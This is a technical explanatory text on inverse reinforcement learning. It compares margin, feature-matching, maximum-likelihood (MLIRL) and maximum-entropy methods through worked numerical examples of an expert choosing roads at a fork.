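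In the three-road example, suppose the loss is 1 for each step in the state with reward x and 2 for each step in the state with reward z. The discounted loss is then 9 for one road and 18 for the other, and the margins require y ≥ x + 1 and y ≥ z + 2. The smallest weights that satisfy both are x = 0, y = 1 and z = −1, which put the roads in the right order. Swapping the two losses gives x = −1 and z = 0, which puts the rejected roads in the wrong order. The expert's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the order of the rejected roads came from the designer's choice of loss. Ratliff and colleagues recommend using the loss this way, to mark actions the designer already knows are poor.

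### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng also search for weights with a wide margin, although a learner who matches the expert's feature totals doesn't need the right ones. The proof takes one line. Write the reward as w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state, and let μ(π) be the policy's feature expectations, meaning its expected discounted total of each feature. The policy's value is then w · μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, and w has length at most 1, then

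|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every such w, including the true one.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy on its list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin of more than ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, where following a mixture means drawing one policy at random at the start and using it throughout.

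If each state at the fork has its own feature, going left has feature expectations (1, 9, 0), and the expert, who goes right, has (1, 0, 9). If the first policy goes left, the weights that separate it most widely from the expert's policy are about (0, −0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 12.7. The best policy for these weights goes right and matches the expert exactly. Because the policies now match, the widest possible margin in the next round is zero, and all the feasible rewards within the length limit, those with y ≥ x, tie for it.

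Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds and the number of example trajectories needed depend on the number of features, not the number of states. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the learner's performance drops by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in that approximation. Leaving out an important feature can therefore make the learner perform much worse.

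The guarantee is also relative to the expert's performance, which may not be optimal. An expert with reward (1, 2, 3) who goes left on one trip in ten earns 27.1 on average, while always going right would earn 28. A learner who matches this expert's features exactly also earns 27.1.

### Experts who are not consistent

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object to both approaches. They argue that margin methods have significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, because people make mistakes and models of the environment leave out things that people respond to.

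If the observer treats all ten trips as optimal, Ng and Russell's program must satisfy y ≥ x for the nine right turns and x ≥ y for the one left turn. The two end states must then have equal rewards, which leaves no gap to maximise, so the penalty reduces the answer to zero. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same outcome when an expert pursues a series of conflicting subgoals. They suggest dividing the record into stretches and inferring a separate reward for each. This helps if the expert's aims changed, but not if the expert made a mistake.

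Slack variables are a more general remedy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents them as the advantage of maximum margin planning, because they allow it to find an informative, non-zero reward from an imperfect expert. This only partly answers the objection. Suppose the loss is 1 for each step in the end state that the expert did not choose. If the penalty is proportional to the slack and large enough, the solution has y − x = 1 whether the expert turns right nine times in ten or six times in ten. The method thus infers the same reward for an expert who strongly tends to go right and one who is close to undecided. Ratliff and colleagues also allow a penalty on the square of the slack, which they used in their experiments, and nothing in the data favours one penalty over the other. With the squared penalty, y − x approaches 0.8 for the first expert and 0.2 for the second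 as the penalty grows.

In practice, noise weakens margin methods, but they remain useful. Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum margin planning on the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its predicted routes shared 75.3 per cent of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The researchers' own method, which gives every route a probability, reached 78.8 per cent.

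They object to feature matching because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing among them. Suppose three roads to the same town differ only in passing 0, 5 or 10 miles of coast, and an expert always takes the 5-mile one. A learner who tosses a coin between the other two also averages 5 miles of coast, and so matches the expert exactly without ever taking the expert's road.

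If the reward is some weight times the miles of coast, the coin toss is exactly as good as the middle road, so the guarantee holds. But the middle road can then be optimal only if the weight is zero. An expert who consistently prefers it probably cares about something else, such as seeing some coast without too long a drive. The guarantee does not apply to that expert, so the coin toss may be a poor imitation.

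### Why a wide margin is not evidence

Ng and Russell assume that the expert is always optimal. Under that assumption, the rewards (1, 2, 3) and (0, −100, 100) both imply that the expert will go right on every trip, so seeing the expert go right can't favour one over the other. Choosing the second because its gap is wider expresses a preference among feasible rewards, which needs some justification other than the behaviour.

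An observer sometimes has good reason to think that only a few states matter to the expert. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's program can be interpreted in Bayesian terms, with sparsity as a prior assumption.

An expert's behaviour could provide evidence about the size of the gap in reward between two actions if experts sometimes chose the worse one, and did so less often when the gap was larger. An observer would then expect left turns on nearly half of all trips under a reward of (1, 2, 2.001) and almost none under (0, −100, 100), so counting left turns could distinguish the two rewards. This requires a model of how often an expert errs, which neither margins nor feature matching provides.

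## Maximum likelihood IRL

Maximum likelihood IRL starts with a model of how often the expert errs. It uses this model to calculate the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate reward, known as the likelihood, and picks the reward with the highest likelihood. Russell sketched this idea in 1998. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues turned it into a short algorithm, MLIRL, in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011), and knew of no earlier explicit description of the approach.

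### The Boltzmann policy

MLIRL assumes that the expert follows a Boltzmann policy:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

The exponential turns each Q-value into a positive number. The denominator, called the normaliser, sums these numbers over all the actions b available in the state, so that the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. If β is zero, every action is equally likely, and if β is very large, the expert almost always takes the best one.

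At the fork, the Q-values differ by 9(y − x). With β = 0.5, the value that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used, the formula simplifies to

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4.5(y − x))).

If the two end states have equal rewards, the expert goes right half the time. If y is 0.2 higher than x, the probability of going right is 0.71, and if y is 1 higher, it is 0.989. The expert makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses, but every action has a probability above zero. A single left turn therefore doesn't rule out rewards with y > x, whereas it would if the expert were optimal. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this property important for modelling people, who often fall short of the optimum in complex tasks.

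Many other formulas would make better actions more likely. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential form from a consistency condition. Suppose the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values, whatever other actions are available. With three actions a, b and c, the probability ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c. Adding differences in Q-values therefore multiplies the ratios, and the only increasing functions with that property are exponentials.

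The condition is less plausible when some actions are near-copies of each other. If the right-hand road has two identical lanes and the model treats each lane as a separate action, it predicts that an expert who is indifferent between the roads will go right two times in three. Pitis offers these conditions as a guide to how an agent should choose, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

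### From reward weights to a likelihood

The algorithm first represents the reward as a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and θ their weights. If each state at the fork has its own feature, the three weights are r0, x and y.

Next, it computes Q-values for the current weights:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a).

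MLIRL sets V(s) to an average of the state's Q-values, weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities, instead of the highest Q-value as in Bellman's equation. The values therefore account for the modelled expert's future mistakes. The average also changes smoothly with the reward weights, unlike the maximum, which has kinks where two actions tie. Because the averages and Q-values depend on each other, the algorithm starts from a guess and updates both repeatedly. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues ran 100 rounds of updates.

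The Q-values determine the Boltzmann policy, and the policy determines the log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ log π(a | s),

where the inner sum runs over the states and actions in trajectory i, and wᵢ records how often that trajectory occurred. The environment's own transition probabilities do not depend on the weights, so the formula can leave them out. Taking logarithms turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum and doesn't change which weights are best.

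Finally, the algorithm uses gradient ascent to increase L. Starting from random weights, it computes the gradient of L, the direction in which L rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step that way. It repeats this a fixed number of times, M, and returns the final weights.

### How the alternatives enter the gradient

The logarithm of the Boltzmann policy has two parts:

log π(a | s) = βQ(s, a) − log Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

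The gradient of the first part is β∇Q(s, a). To differentiate the second, divide the gradient of the sum by the sum itself. This gives Σ_b β∇Q(s, b) exp(βQ(s, b)), divided by the normaliser, and each exponential over the normaliser is just π(b | s). Therefore

∇log π(a | s) = β [∇Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) ∇Q(s, b)].

*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) gives the same formula in terms of the temperature, 1/β. A change in the weights makes the observed action more probable only if it raises that action's Q-value by more than it raises the average Q-value over all the actions.

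Without the normaliser, only the first part would remain, and the algorithm could increase it indefinitely by adding a constant to every reward. The normaliser prevents this because the constant raises both parts equally, which leaves the likelihood unchanged. The actions that the expert did not take therefore affect the result through the normaliser.

At the fork, with the weights in the order r0, x, y, the gradient of Q(right) is (1, 0, 9) and that of Q(left) is (1, 9, 0). These are the discounted totals of each feature that Abbeel and Ng's method tries to match. A right turn contributes

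4.5 × P(left) × (0, −1, 1),

and a left turn contributes 4.5 × P(right) × (0, 1, −1). Each right turn thus raises y and lowers x by the same amount. The push is strong while the model still considers a left turn likely, and fades as it becomes confident. The gradient never changes r0 or the sum x + y, so both keep whatever values the random start gave them.

With three roads, each time the expert takes the road to y, the estimated reward of x falls in proportion to P(x) and that of z in proportion to P(z). The observer can also use the expert's mistakes to rank the rejected roads, a ranking that margin methods left to the designer. Under the true rewards x = 2, y = 3 and z = 1, an expert with β = 0.5 takes the road to x about 90 times as often as the road to z. But the expert chooses x on only about one trip in 90, so the observer needs a long record.

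Babeş-Vroman and colleagues present MLIRL as their answer to the problem that infinitely many rewards fit a policy. It searches for a reward that explains why the observed behaviour is optimal and why the other possible behaviours are not. They write that, by favouring the observed behaviour, it "implicitly assigns low probability to unobserved behavior". In a state the expert visited, this follows because the action probabilities add up to one. But the log-likelihood has one term for each observed choice, so it has none for states the expert never entered. Vroman, the first author of the 2011 paper, repeats the explanation of why other behaviours are not optimal in her thesis but omits the sentence about low probability.

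### Computing the gradient

The reward affects the likelihood only through the Q-values. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which describes a maximum likelihood method that trains neural networks on recorded data, notes that the gradient with respect to the reward is zero if the learner holds its Q-function fixed. The algorithm therefore has to compute how every Q-value changes with every reward weight.

Vroman does this by updating the derivatives in the same sweeps as the values. For a weight θⱼ and its feature φⱼ,

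∂Q(s, a)/∂θⱼ = φⱼ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∂V(s′)/∂θⱼ,

∂V(s)/∂θⱼ = Σₐ [π(a | s) ∂Q(s, a)/∂θⱼ + Q(s, a) ∂π(a | s)/∂θⱼ].

In the second line, the first term accounts for the change in each action's value, and the second for the change in how often the expert takes that action.

Vroman also shows that the true reward is a stationary point of this procedure. If the expert follows the Boltzmann policy for some set of weights, the expected gradient at those weights is zero because the contributions from different actions cancel. For instance, if P(right) is 0.8, eight trips in ten push the weights towards favouring right with a strength proportional to 0.2, and two in ten push them towards favouring left with a strength proportional to 0.8.

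Gradient ascent may also stop at other points, though. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a method closely related to MLIRL, in which the expert earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. When the outcome of every action is certain, maximising the likelihood is equivalent to a convex problem, so every local optimum is also global. When outcomes are random, the problem is not convex in general, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum that depends on the starting weights.

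### Ten right turns

The table gives the likelihood of two records of ten trips under different rewards, with β = 0.5.

| y − x | P(right) | Ten right turns | Eight right, two left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.711 | 0.033 | 0.0055 |
| 0.308 | 0.800 | 0.107 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.895 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.00000002 |

Suppose first that the expert goes right all ten times. The zero reward, like every other reward with x = y, gives this record a probability of about 0.001. A reward with y − x = 1 makes the record about 900 times as probable. Ng and Russell's program also rejects the zero reward, but only because it selects for wide gaps. Here the behaviour itself is evidence against the zero reward, because an indifferent expert would rarely go right ten times in a row. Any value of y − x below about 0.23 gives the record a probability of less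 than 5 per cent.

However, no finite reward maximises the likelihood, which keeps rising towards 1 as y − x grows. Suppose gradient ascent starts with x = y and uses a step size of 0.01. The difference y − x is 0.45 after one step, 1.34 after 100 and 1.85 after 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 0.5. Because the likelihood barely changes once y − x is above 1, the data rule out small differences but provide almost no information about how large the difference is.

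Something other than the data must therefore stop the growth. Ratia and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so y − x at the fork can be at most 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* limits the length of the weight vector. A prior that makes very large rewards improbable, as in Bayesian IRL, would also work.

MLIRL stops after a fixed number of steps, M. Vroman tried several values of M and kept the one that gave the best results. This is a form of early stopping, but someone who doesn't know the true reward cannot choose M by checking how well the learned policy performs under that reward.

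Suppose that the expert goes right eight times and left twice. The gradient is zero when the model's probability of going right equals the observed frequency, 0.8. This requires 4.5(y − x) = log 4, so y − x is about 0.308. A larger difference would make the right turns more probable but the left turns much less probable. At y − x = 1, the record is less probable than under the zero reward. The expert's mistakes therefore keep the estimated difference finite, whereas with a perfect record the likelihood would keep rising as the difference grew.

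The best likelihood in this case is only 0.0067, because any particular sequence of eight right turns and two left turns is improbable. This number matters only in comparison with the likelihoods of other rewards. Every reward with y − x = 0.308 gives this same likelihood, whatever r0 and x are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that even complete knowledge of a Boltzmann policy leaves potential shaping and S′-redistribution undetermined.

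### Inverse temperature and the scale of the reward

The estimate of 0.308 also depends on the assumption that β is 0.5. With β = 0.75, the value Vroman used in her thesis, the same ten trips give 0.205, and with β = 5 they give 0.031. The policy depends on β multiplied by the Q-values, so multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves the policy the same. This still holds when MLIRL averages Q-values, because the same change makes the averages exactly 10 times as large. So an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an expert has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

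With one expert and unbounded weights, β only sets the units of the reward. The choice of β matters more when the weights are bounded. Under Ratia and colleagues' constraint, an observer who sets β to 0.1 cannot explain the eight right turns in ten, because the largest allowed difference gives a right turn a probability of only 0.71.

The choice of β also matters when several experts share a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes a standard method that assigns each expert a β in advance, possibly based on how far that expert falls short of the optimum, and then fits a single reward to all of them. Suppose one expert goes right eight times in ten and another six times in ten. A single reward can match both frequencies only if the first expert's β is about 3.4 times the second's. If the observer assumes the two β values are equal, the best fit is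 y − x = 0.188, which predicts seven right turns in ten for each expert.

### Tests on simulated tasks

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate MLIRL on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles in the middle. An expert walks once from the start to the goal by a shortest path that avoids the puddles. The reward has three features, for ground, puddles and the goal. MLIRL gives the goal the highest weight and puddles a lower weight than ground. Under this reward, the observed path has a likelihood of 0.1662, about the same as eight moves with a probability of 0.8 each. This is high for an entire path, since eight random choices among four directions would have a likelihood of 0.000015.

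The researchers point out that the expert may not care about puddles, since the path is one of many shortest paths to the goal. MLIRL infers a dislike of puddles because that makes the path more probable. A single path is weaker evidence of this dislike when it is easier to miss the puddles by chance. If a quarter of the shortest paths are dry, an expert who ignores puddles and picks among these paths at random stays dry one time in four. The observed path is then at most about four times as probable for an expert who avoids puddles as for one who ignores them. Maximum likelihood returns the best-fitting reward without measuring this uncertainty.

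The larger test used a 16 × 16 grid divided into 16 square regions of 4 × 4 cells, each with its own feature. The researchers drew the true weights at random. Agents could move in four directions, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of not going as intended. The optimal policy for the true reward generated trajectories of 60 steps. The researchers gave seven methods increasing numbers of these trajectories and scored each by the reward its policy collected, averaged over five repetitions. With 30 or more trajectories, MLIRL did best. Two linear programming methods also did well, while Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method did worse. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suggest that maximum entropy needs longer trajectories.

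Vroman's later version of this experiment weakens the case for MLIRL over its closest rival, policy matching. This older method adjusts the reward until the learner's action probabilities are close to the expert's. Vroman used β = 0.75 and ran most of the methods for 1,000 steps, and this time MLIRL and policy matching tied for first place. Their objectives are similar. Ratia and colleagues show that MLIRL's log-likelihood also compares the expert's action frequencies with the model's probabilities, weighting each state by the share of time the expert spent there. The main difference is that policy matching penalises squared errors.

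Both experiments measured success at apprenticeship, not how close the learned weights were to the true ones. They used optimal experts, so the likelihood probably had no finite maximum, as in the example of the ten right turns. This would not have hurt the scores much, since the scale of the weights does not affect the optimal policy.

Ratia and colleagues independently tested a version of the likelihood method that applies the Boltzmann policy to the optimal Q-values instead of MLIRL's averaged ones. They compared it with policy matching and with MWAL, a feature-matching method, on a sailing problem. A boat has to reach a goal as quickly as possible in a changing wind, with a penalty of 100,000 for sailing straight into the wind. The expert's average return was −11.76. With 5,120 expert trajectories, the likelihood method also achieved −11.76 with each of the three ways of computing the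 gradient that they tried. Policy matching scored between −416 and −2,035, and MWAL between −395 and −16,814.

Most of these losses came from a few disastrous actions. In one comparison, policy matching and the likelihood method each agreed with the expert in 93.91 per cent of states, but their returns were −416 and −11.76 respectively. Approximating the gradient did not make the likelihood method perform worse here, and it cut the running time from 332 seconds to 35.

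All these tests gave the learner features that could express the true reward. In her thesis, Vroman constructs a case where the features cannot express it. States can be red, striped, both or neither, and the expert wants states that are both. The learner models the reward as a weighted sum of the two features. One road visits a red and striped state every third step. Two others alternate between states that are only red and states that are only striped, and a fourth has neither feature. If the two weights add up to more than zero, at least one of the alternating roads looks better than the expert's, since it collects each feature more often. If they add up to zero or less, the road with no features looks at least as good. No pair of weights can therefore make the expert's road the unique best choice. MLIRL did worse here than choosing at random, because it consistently took a wrong road.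 When Vroman replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree but kept the likelihood approach, the learner behaved optimally.

### Demonstrations with different aims

In their 2011 paper, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues developed MLIRL mainly to handle demonstrations with different aims. A driver may be heading for the shops one day and rushing to a meeting the next, and the recordings usually aren't labelled with the aim. The researchers assume that there are at most K aims, each with its own reward weights, and that the expert pursues one of them in each trajectory.

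They fit this model with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for problems with missing information, here the cluster labels. EM alternates between two steps. The first step estimates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster, which is proportional to the cluster's share of the data multiplied by the likelihood of the trajectory under the cluster's reward. The second step updates the shares and uses MLIRL to fit a new reward to each cluster, weighting every trajectory by its probability of belonging to that cluster.

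The first test used the puddle grid and 12 trajectories, five from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. With K set to 5, the method found two distinct policies, one for each expert, and three copies. It assigned the clear trajectories to the right experts and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters. After the first round, for example, it gave one path from the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other expert. This shows that the method can work, but the test was small, and the researchers matched the clusters to the experts by hand.

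The method needs trajectories that contain several informative choices. Suppose each trajectory is a single trip through the fork, with eight right turns and two left turns in total. One expert with y − x = 0.308 fits this record exactly as well as two perfectly consistent experts, one who always turns right and one who always turns left, because both models give a right turn a probability of 0.8. Now suppose there are two trajectories of five trips each, one with only right turns and the other with only left turns. The best single reward gives this record a probability of about 0.001, while two equally common experts with opposite preferences give it nearly 0.25.

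The second test used a simulated motorway, on which a person drove in four styles. In the first, the driver avoided both collisions and leaving the road. In the second, the driver avoided only collisions. In the third, the driver hit every car but stayed on the road, and in the fourth, the driver hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. In Vroman's later version, each style supplied three trajectories of 60 steps, and she measured how much value each learner lost when imitating the second style. Treating all 12 trajectories as the work of one expert gave a loss of 1.45. Clustering them with EM reduced the loss greatly only with the methods that maximise a likelihood, to an average of 0.32 with MLIRL and 0.44 with a maximum entropy method. The other five methods lost between 1.37 and 1.78 inside EM, and four of them did worse than not clustering.

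To imitate a new driver, the learner computes the probability that the driver belongs to each cluster, averages the clusters' rewards weighted by these probabilities, and plans with the result. This would maximise the expected reward if the clusters' rewards were on a common scale, but maximum likelihood does not guarantee a common scale. Suppose one cluster contains eight right turns and two left turns, which gives y − x = 0.308, and another contains ten left turns, which gives y − x = −1.85 after 1,000 steps of gradient ascent. If a new driver has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to the first cluster, the averaged difference is still about −0.12, so the learner goes left. The second cluster has more influence only because its members were more consistent and the algorithm kept increasing the difference between its rewards.

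### Whether the averaged values converge

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether the repeated averaging converges. Repeatedly applying Bellman's equation does converge, because it takes a maximum instead of an average, and taking a maximum never enlarges an error.

The Boltzmann average can enlarge an error. Suppose β is 0.5 and two actions have Q-values of 4.8 and 0, so the average is 4.40. Raising the first Q-value by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 raises the average by 0.12, because the better action now has a higher value and the expert takes it more often. After discounting by 0.9, the change is 0.108, which is still larger than the original 0.1.

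*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) describes an environment with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. For a range of β that includes 16.55, two different sets of values satisfy the averaging equations in this environment, and the initial guess determines which set the sweeps approach. In MLIRL, a single reward can therefore imply two Boltzmann policies, and so two likelihoods for the same data.

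Such failures seem to be uncommon. When Asadi and Littman generated 200 random environments, the sweeps failed to finish within 1,000 rounds in eight of them, and three had more than one solution. MLIRL also always returns an answer because it runs a fixed number of sweeps, although that answer may depend on the initial guess and the number of sweeps. A small β offers less protection than it seems to, because only the product of β and the reward matters. If gradient ascent keeps increasing the reward, the effect is the same as raising β.

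Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019) later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, that with a fixed β the averaged values end up within log(k)/(β(1 − γ)) of the optimal values, where k is the number of actions. *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for agents that learn Q-values from experience. With two actions, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, Pan and colleagues' bound is about 14. The values of the fork's end states under the reward (1, 2, 3) are only 10 apart, so the bound is not very informative in this case. It also does not guarantee a single solution.

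Pan and colleagues restore convergence by raising β without limit over successive sweeps, which yields the optimal values. Ratia and colleagues use those values in a Boltzmann policy, which removes the problem of multiple solutions. In the resulting model, the expert may choose a suboptimal action now but expects to act optimally at every later step.

Asadi and Littman propose a different average, which they call mellowmax, and name MLIRL among the methods that might benefit from it:

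V(s) = (1/ω) log[(1/k) Σₐ exp(ωQ(s, a))],

where ω plays a role similar to that of β. It never enlarges an error, so the sweeps always converge to a single solution. In their 200 random environments, it had no failures.

Most recent maximum likelihood methods use a closely related formula, the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)).

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) builds its Boltzmann policy from soft Q-values. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) defines the problem as having two levels. The outer level adjusts the reward to raise the likelihood, and the inner level solves for the expert's soft-optimal policy.

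The soft equation also has a single solution for each β, but it changes what the expert values. Suppose β is 0.5 and a state offers one action worth 3. If the expert gains a second action worth 1, MLIRL's average falls from 3 to 2.46, because the expert will sometimes choose the worse one by mistake, while the soft value rises from 3 to 3.63. Pitis interprets the increase as the value of being able to choose.

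This difference can change the inferred reward. Suppose the left-hand end state at the fork has two identical actions, the right-hand one has only one, and an expert goes each way equally often. MLIRL's average implies that y and x are equal. The soft equation gives the left-hand state a bonus at every step for its extra action, so y must be 1.39 higher than x to account for the same behaviour. Mellowmax divides by the number of actions, which cancels the bonus for identical actions, so it also implies that y and x are equal.

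## What it means for behaviour to be unobserved

Unobserved behaviour can be an action the expert could have taken but declined, an action in a state the expert never reached, or a whole path the expert never followed. Only declined actions enter the likelihood directly, but Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did not separate the three kinds when they wrote that MLIRL implicitly gives unobserved behaviour a low probability.

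### Declined actions, unreached states and untaken paths

In one version of the fork, turning left leads to a second fork, where the agent chooses between end states with rewards b and c. Turning right leads, after one extra step, to an end state with reward y. An expert who always turns right declines the left turn on every trip, so the Q-value of turning left enters the normaliser each time.

The expert never chooses between b and c, so these two rewards affect the likelihood only through the Q-value of the left turn, which is r0 plus 0.9 times the value of the second fork. If b and c start equal, gradient ascent lowers each of them half as fast as it raises y. Swapping b and c leaves the likelihood unchanged, so we cannot tell which of the two this expert would choose, however many right turns we observe.

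If no action available to the expert leads towards a state, even indirectly, the Q-values of the expert's actions do not depend on what happens in that state. If the state also has its own separate reward, the gradient for that reward is zero. In MLIRL the reward keeps its random starting value, and in Bayesian IRL only the prior determines its estimate.

An expert can also take every action at some point and still leave some paths untaken. Suppose a driver passes two forks, and the roads from the first rejoin before the second. The driver goes left at both forks on five trips and right at both on five others. Each fork then has five left turns and five right turns, so MLIRL infers no preference at either. If the driver were indifferent, the second turn would match the first on all ten trips with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. No reward that depends only on state and action can explain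 the pattern, because the driver reaches the second fork in the same state by either road. The missing paths are evidence that the model has left something out, such as a second destination.

### How much an absence proves

An expert who is indifferent between two actions produces any particular sequence of n choices with probability (1/2)ⁿ. No reward can give the same sequence a probability above 1. The likelihood ratio favouring a preference over indifference is therefore at most 2ⁿ after n choices.

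Suppose a walker steps round a puddle when the wet and dry routes are otherwise equally good. This choice is at most twice as likely if the walker dislikes puddles as it is if the walker is indifferent to them, so an observer who began with even odds should now put the probability of a dislike at no more than two in three. Ten avoided puddles can raise this factor of 2 to as much as 1,024 and the probability to 99.9 per cent, but the factor comes close to that limit only if the preference is strong. For the fork with β = 0.5, ten right turns favour y − x = 0.2 over indifference by a factor of only 34.

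The limit also assumes that a walker indifferent to puddles would have had an even chance of getting wet. If such a walker would have avoided each puddle 95 per cent of the time anyway, because it lay off the obvious route, ten dry walks favour the view that the walker dislikes puddles by a factor of at most 1.7. It would take about 135 such walks to reach 1,000. In general the limit is 1/pⁿ, where p is the probability that an indifferent expert would have avoided the action on each of n occasions. An expert who never had the chance to take an action avoids it with certainty under every reward, so p is 1 and the avoidance provides no evidence about the reward.

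A large factor also does not identify the reason for the choice. If the walker avoids the same puddle ten times, and the wet route also goes past a barking dog, the ten walks are strong evidence that the walker prefers the dry route but no evidence about whether the walker dislikes the puddle or the dog. Avoiding ten puddles in different places, only one near a dog, would be much more informative, provided the learner assumes a puddle matters equally everywhere.

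### Separate rewards and shared features

A learner that gives each state its own reward can learn that one wet road is bad without learning anything about the next. If it instead gives all puddles one shared weight, it lowers that weight after the walker's first detour, and so predicts that the walker will avoid puddles even in a town where nobody has watched the walker.

Ziebart and colleagues relied on this kind of extrapolation in their study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Their model of the road network had more than 300,000 states, one per road segment, but they had only about 1,850 trips to learn from, far too few to estimate a separate reward for each segment. Instead, they described every path by 22 totals, such as miles of interstate, miles of slow road and the number of hard left turns, and learned one weight for each. They also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment,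 which discourages routes made of many short roads. With these weights, the model can assign a reward to a street that no taxi in the data used.

The features determine which unvisited places the learner treats as similar to visited ones. If drivers avoid a slow road because it has a dangerous junction, and the features record only the road's speed, the learner will avoid slow roads across the city. This mistake won't show up in the likelihood if the drivers never went near the other slow roads.

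### Competition between whole paths

MLIRL and Bayesian IRL compare an action with the other actions in the same state. Ziebart's maximum entropy IRL compares a whole path with all the other paths the expert could have followed.

The method starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's average feature totals, f̃. Many probability distributions over paths ζ meet this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference among paths beyond what the totals require.

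To find the distribution, give each feature constraint a multiplier θ, give the requirement that probabilities sum to one a multiplier μ, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + μ = 0,

where f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals. Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ′)) over all paths ζ′.

The multipliers are reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Every path available to the expert adds to the normaliser Z(θ), including those the expert did not take.

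The average log-likelihood of the observed paths is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ). Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the model's expected feature totals, so

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ).

If the expert passes more coast than the model predicts, the weight on coast rises until the two amounts are equal. Maximising the likelihood therefore matches the expert's features and also selects one distribution from the many that match them.

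If drivers choosing among the three roads with 0, 5 and 10 miles of coast average 8 miles of coast, the model gives the roads probabilities of 0.08, 0.24 and 0.68, with a weight of 0.21 per mile. If they average 5 miles, the weight is zero and each road gets a probability of a third. An expert who always takes the middle road also averages 5 miles, so the model still gives each road a third. Maximum entropy picks a single distribution, but it can't supply a feature that would explain why the expert never took the other two roads.

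A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination. For each state, they sum the exponentiated rewards of all paths from there to the destination. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn. A forward pass then uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state under the model, which is enough to calculate the gradient.

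### Three roads from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of competition with three equally good paths from A to B. One path leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road out of A and split later. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that compares actions state by state gives each of the two roads out of A a probability of one half, then divides the shared road's half equally at the split. The separate path therefore gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. This model's probabilities can change on the return trip from B, although the roads are the same.

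This effect is called label bias. The action-based model compares a path only with others that branch off at the same point, so a path through many junctions loses probability at each one, and the best path may not be the most probable. Suppose one of the two paths that split is better than both other paths by 0.3, with β = 1 and no discounting. The model gives it a probability of 33 per cent, against 43 per cent for the separate path. It becomes the most probable of the three only when its advantage reaches 0.48.

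The inferred reward also depends on the model. If drivers use all three paths equally often, both models fit the data perfectly, but the path model assigns the paths equal rewards, while the action-based model assigns the separate path a reward lower by log 2, or about 0.69. This is because the action-based model predicts that half the drivers would take the separate path if the rewards were equal.

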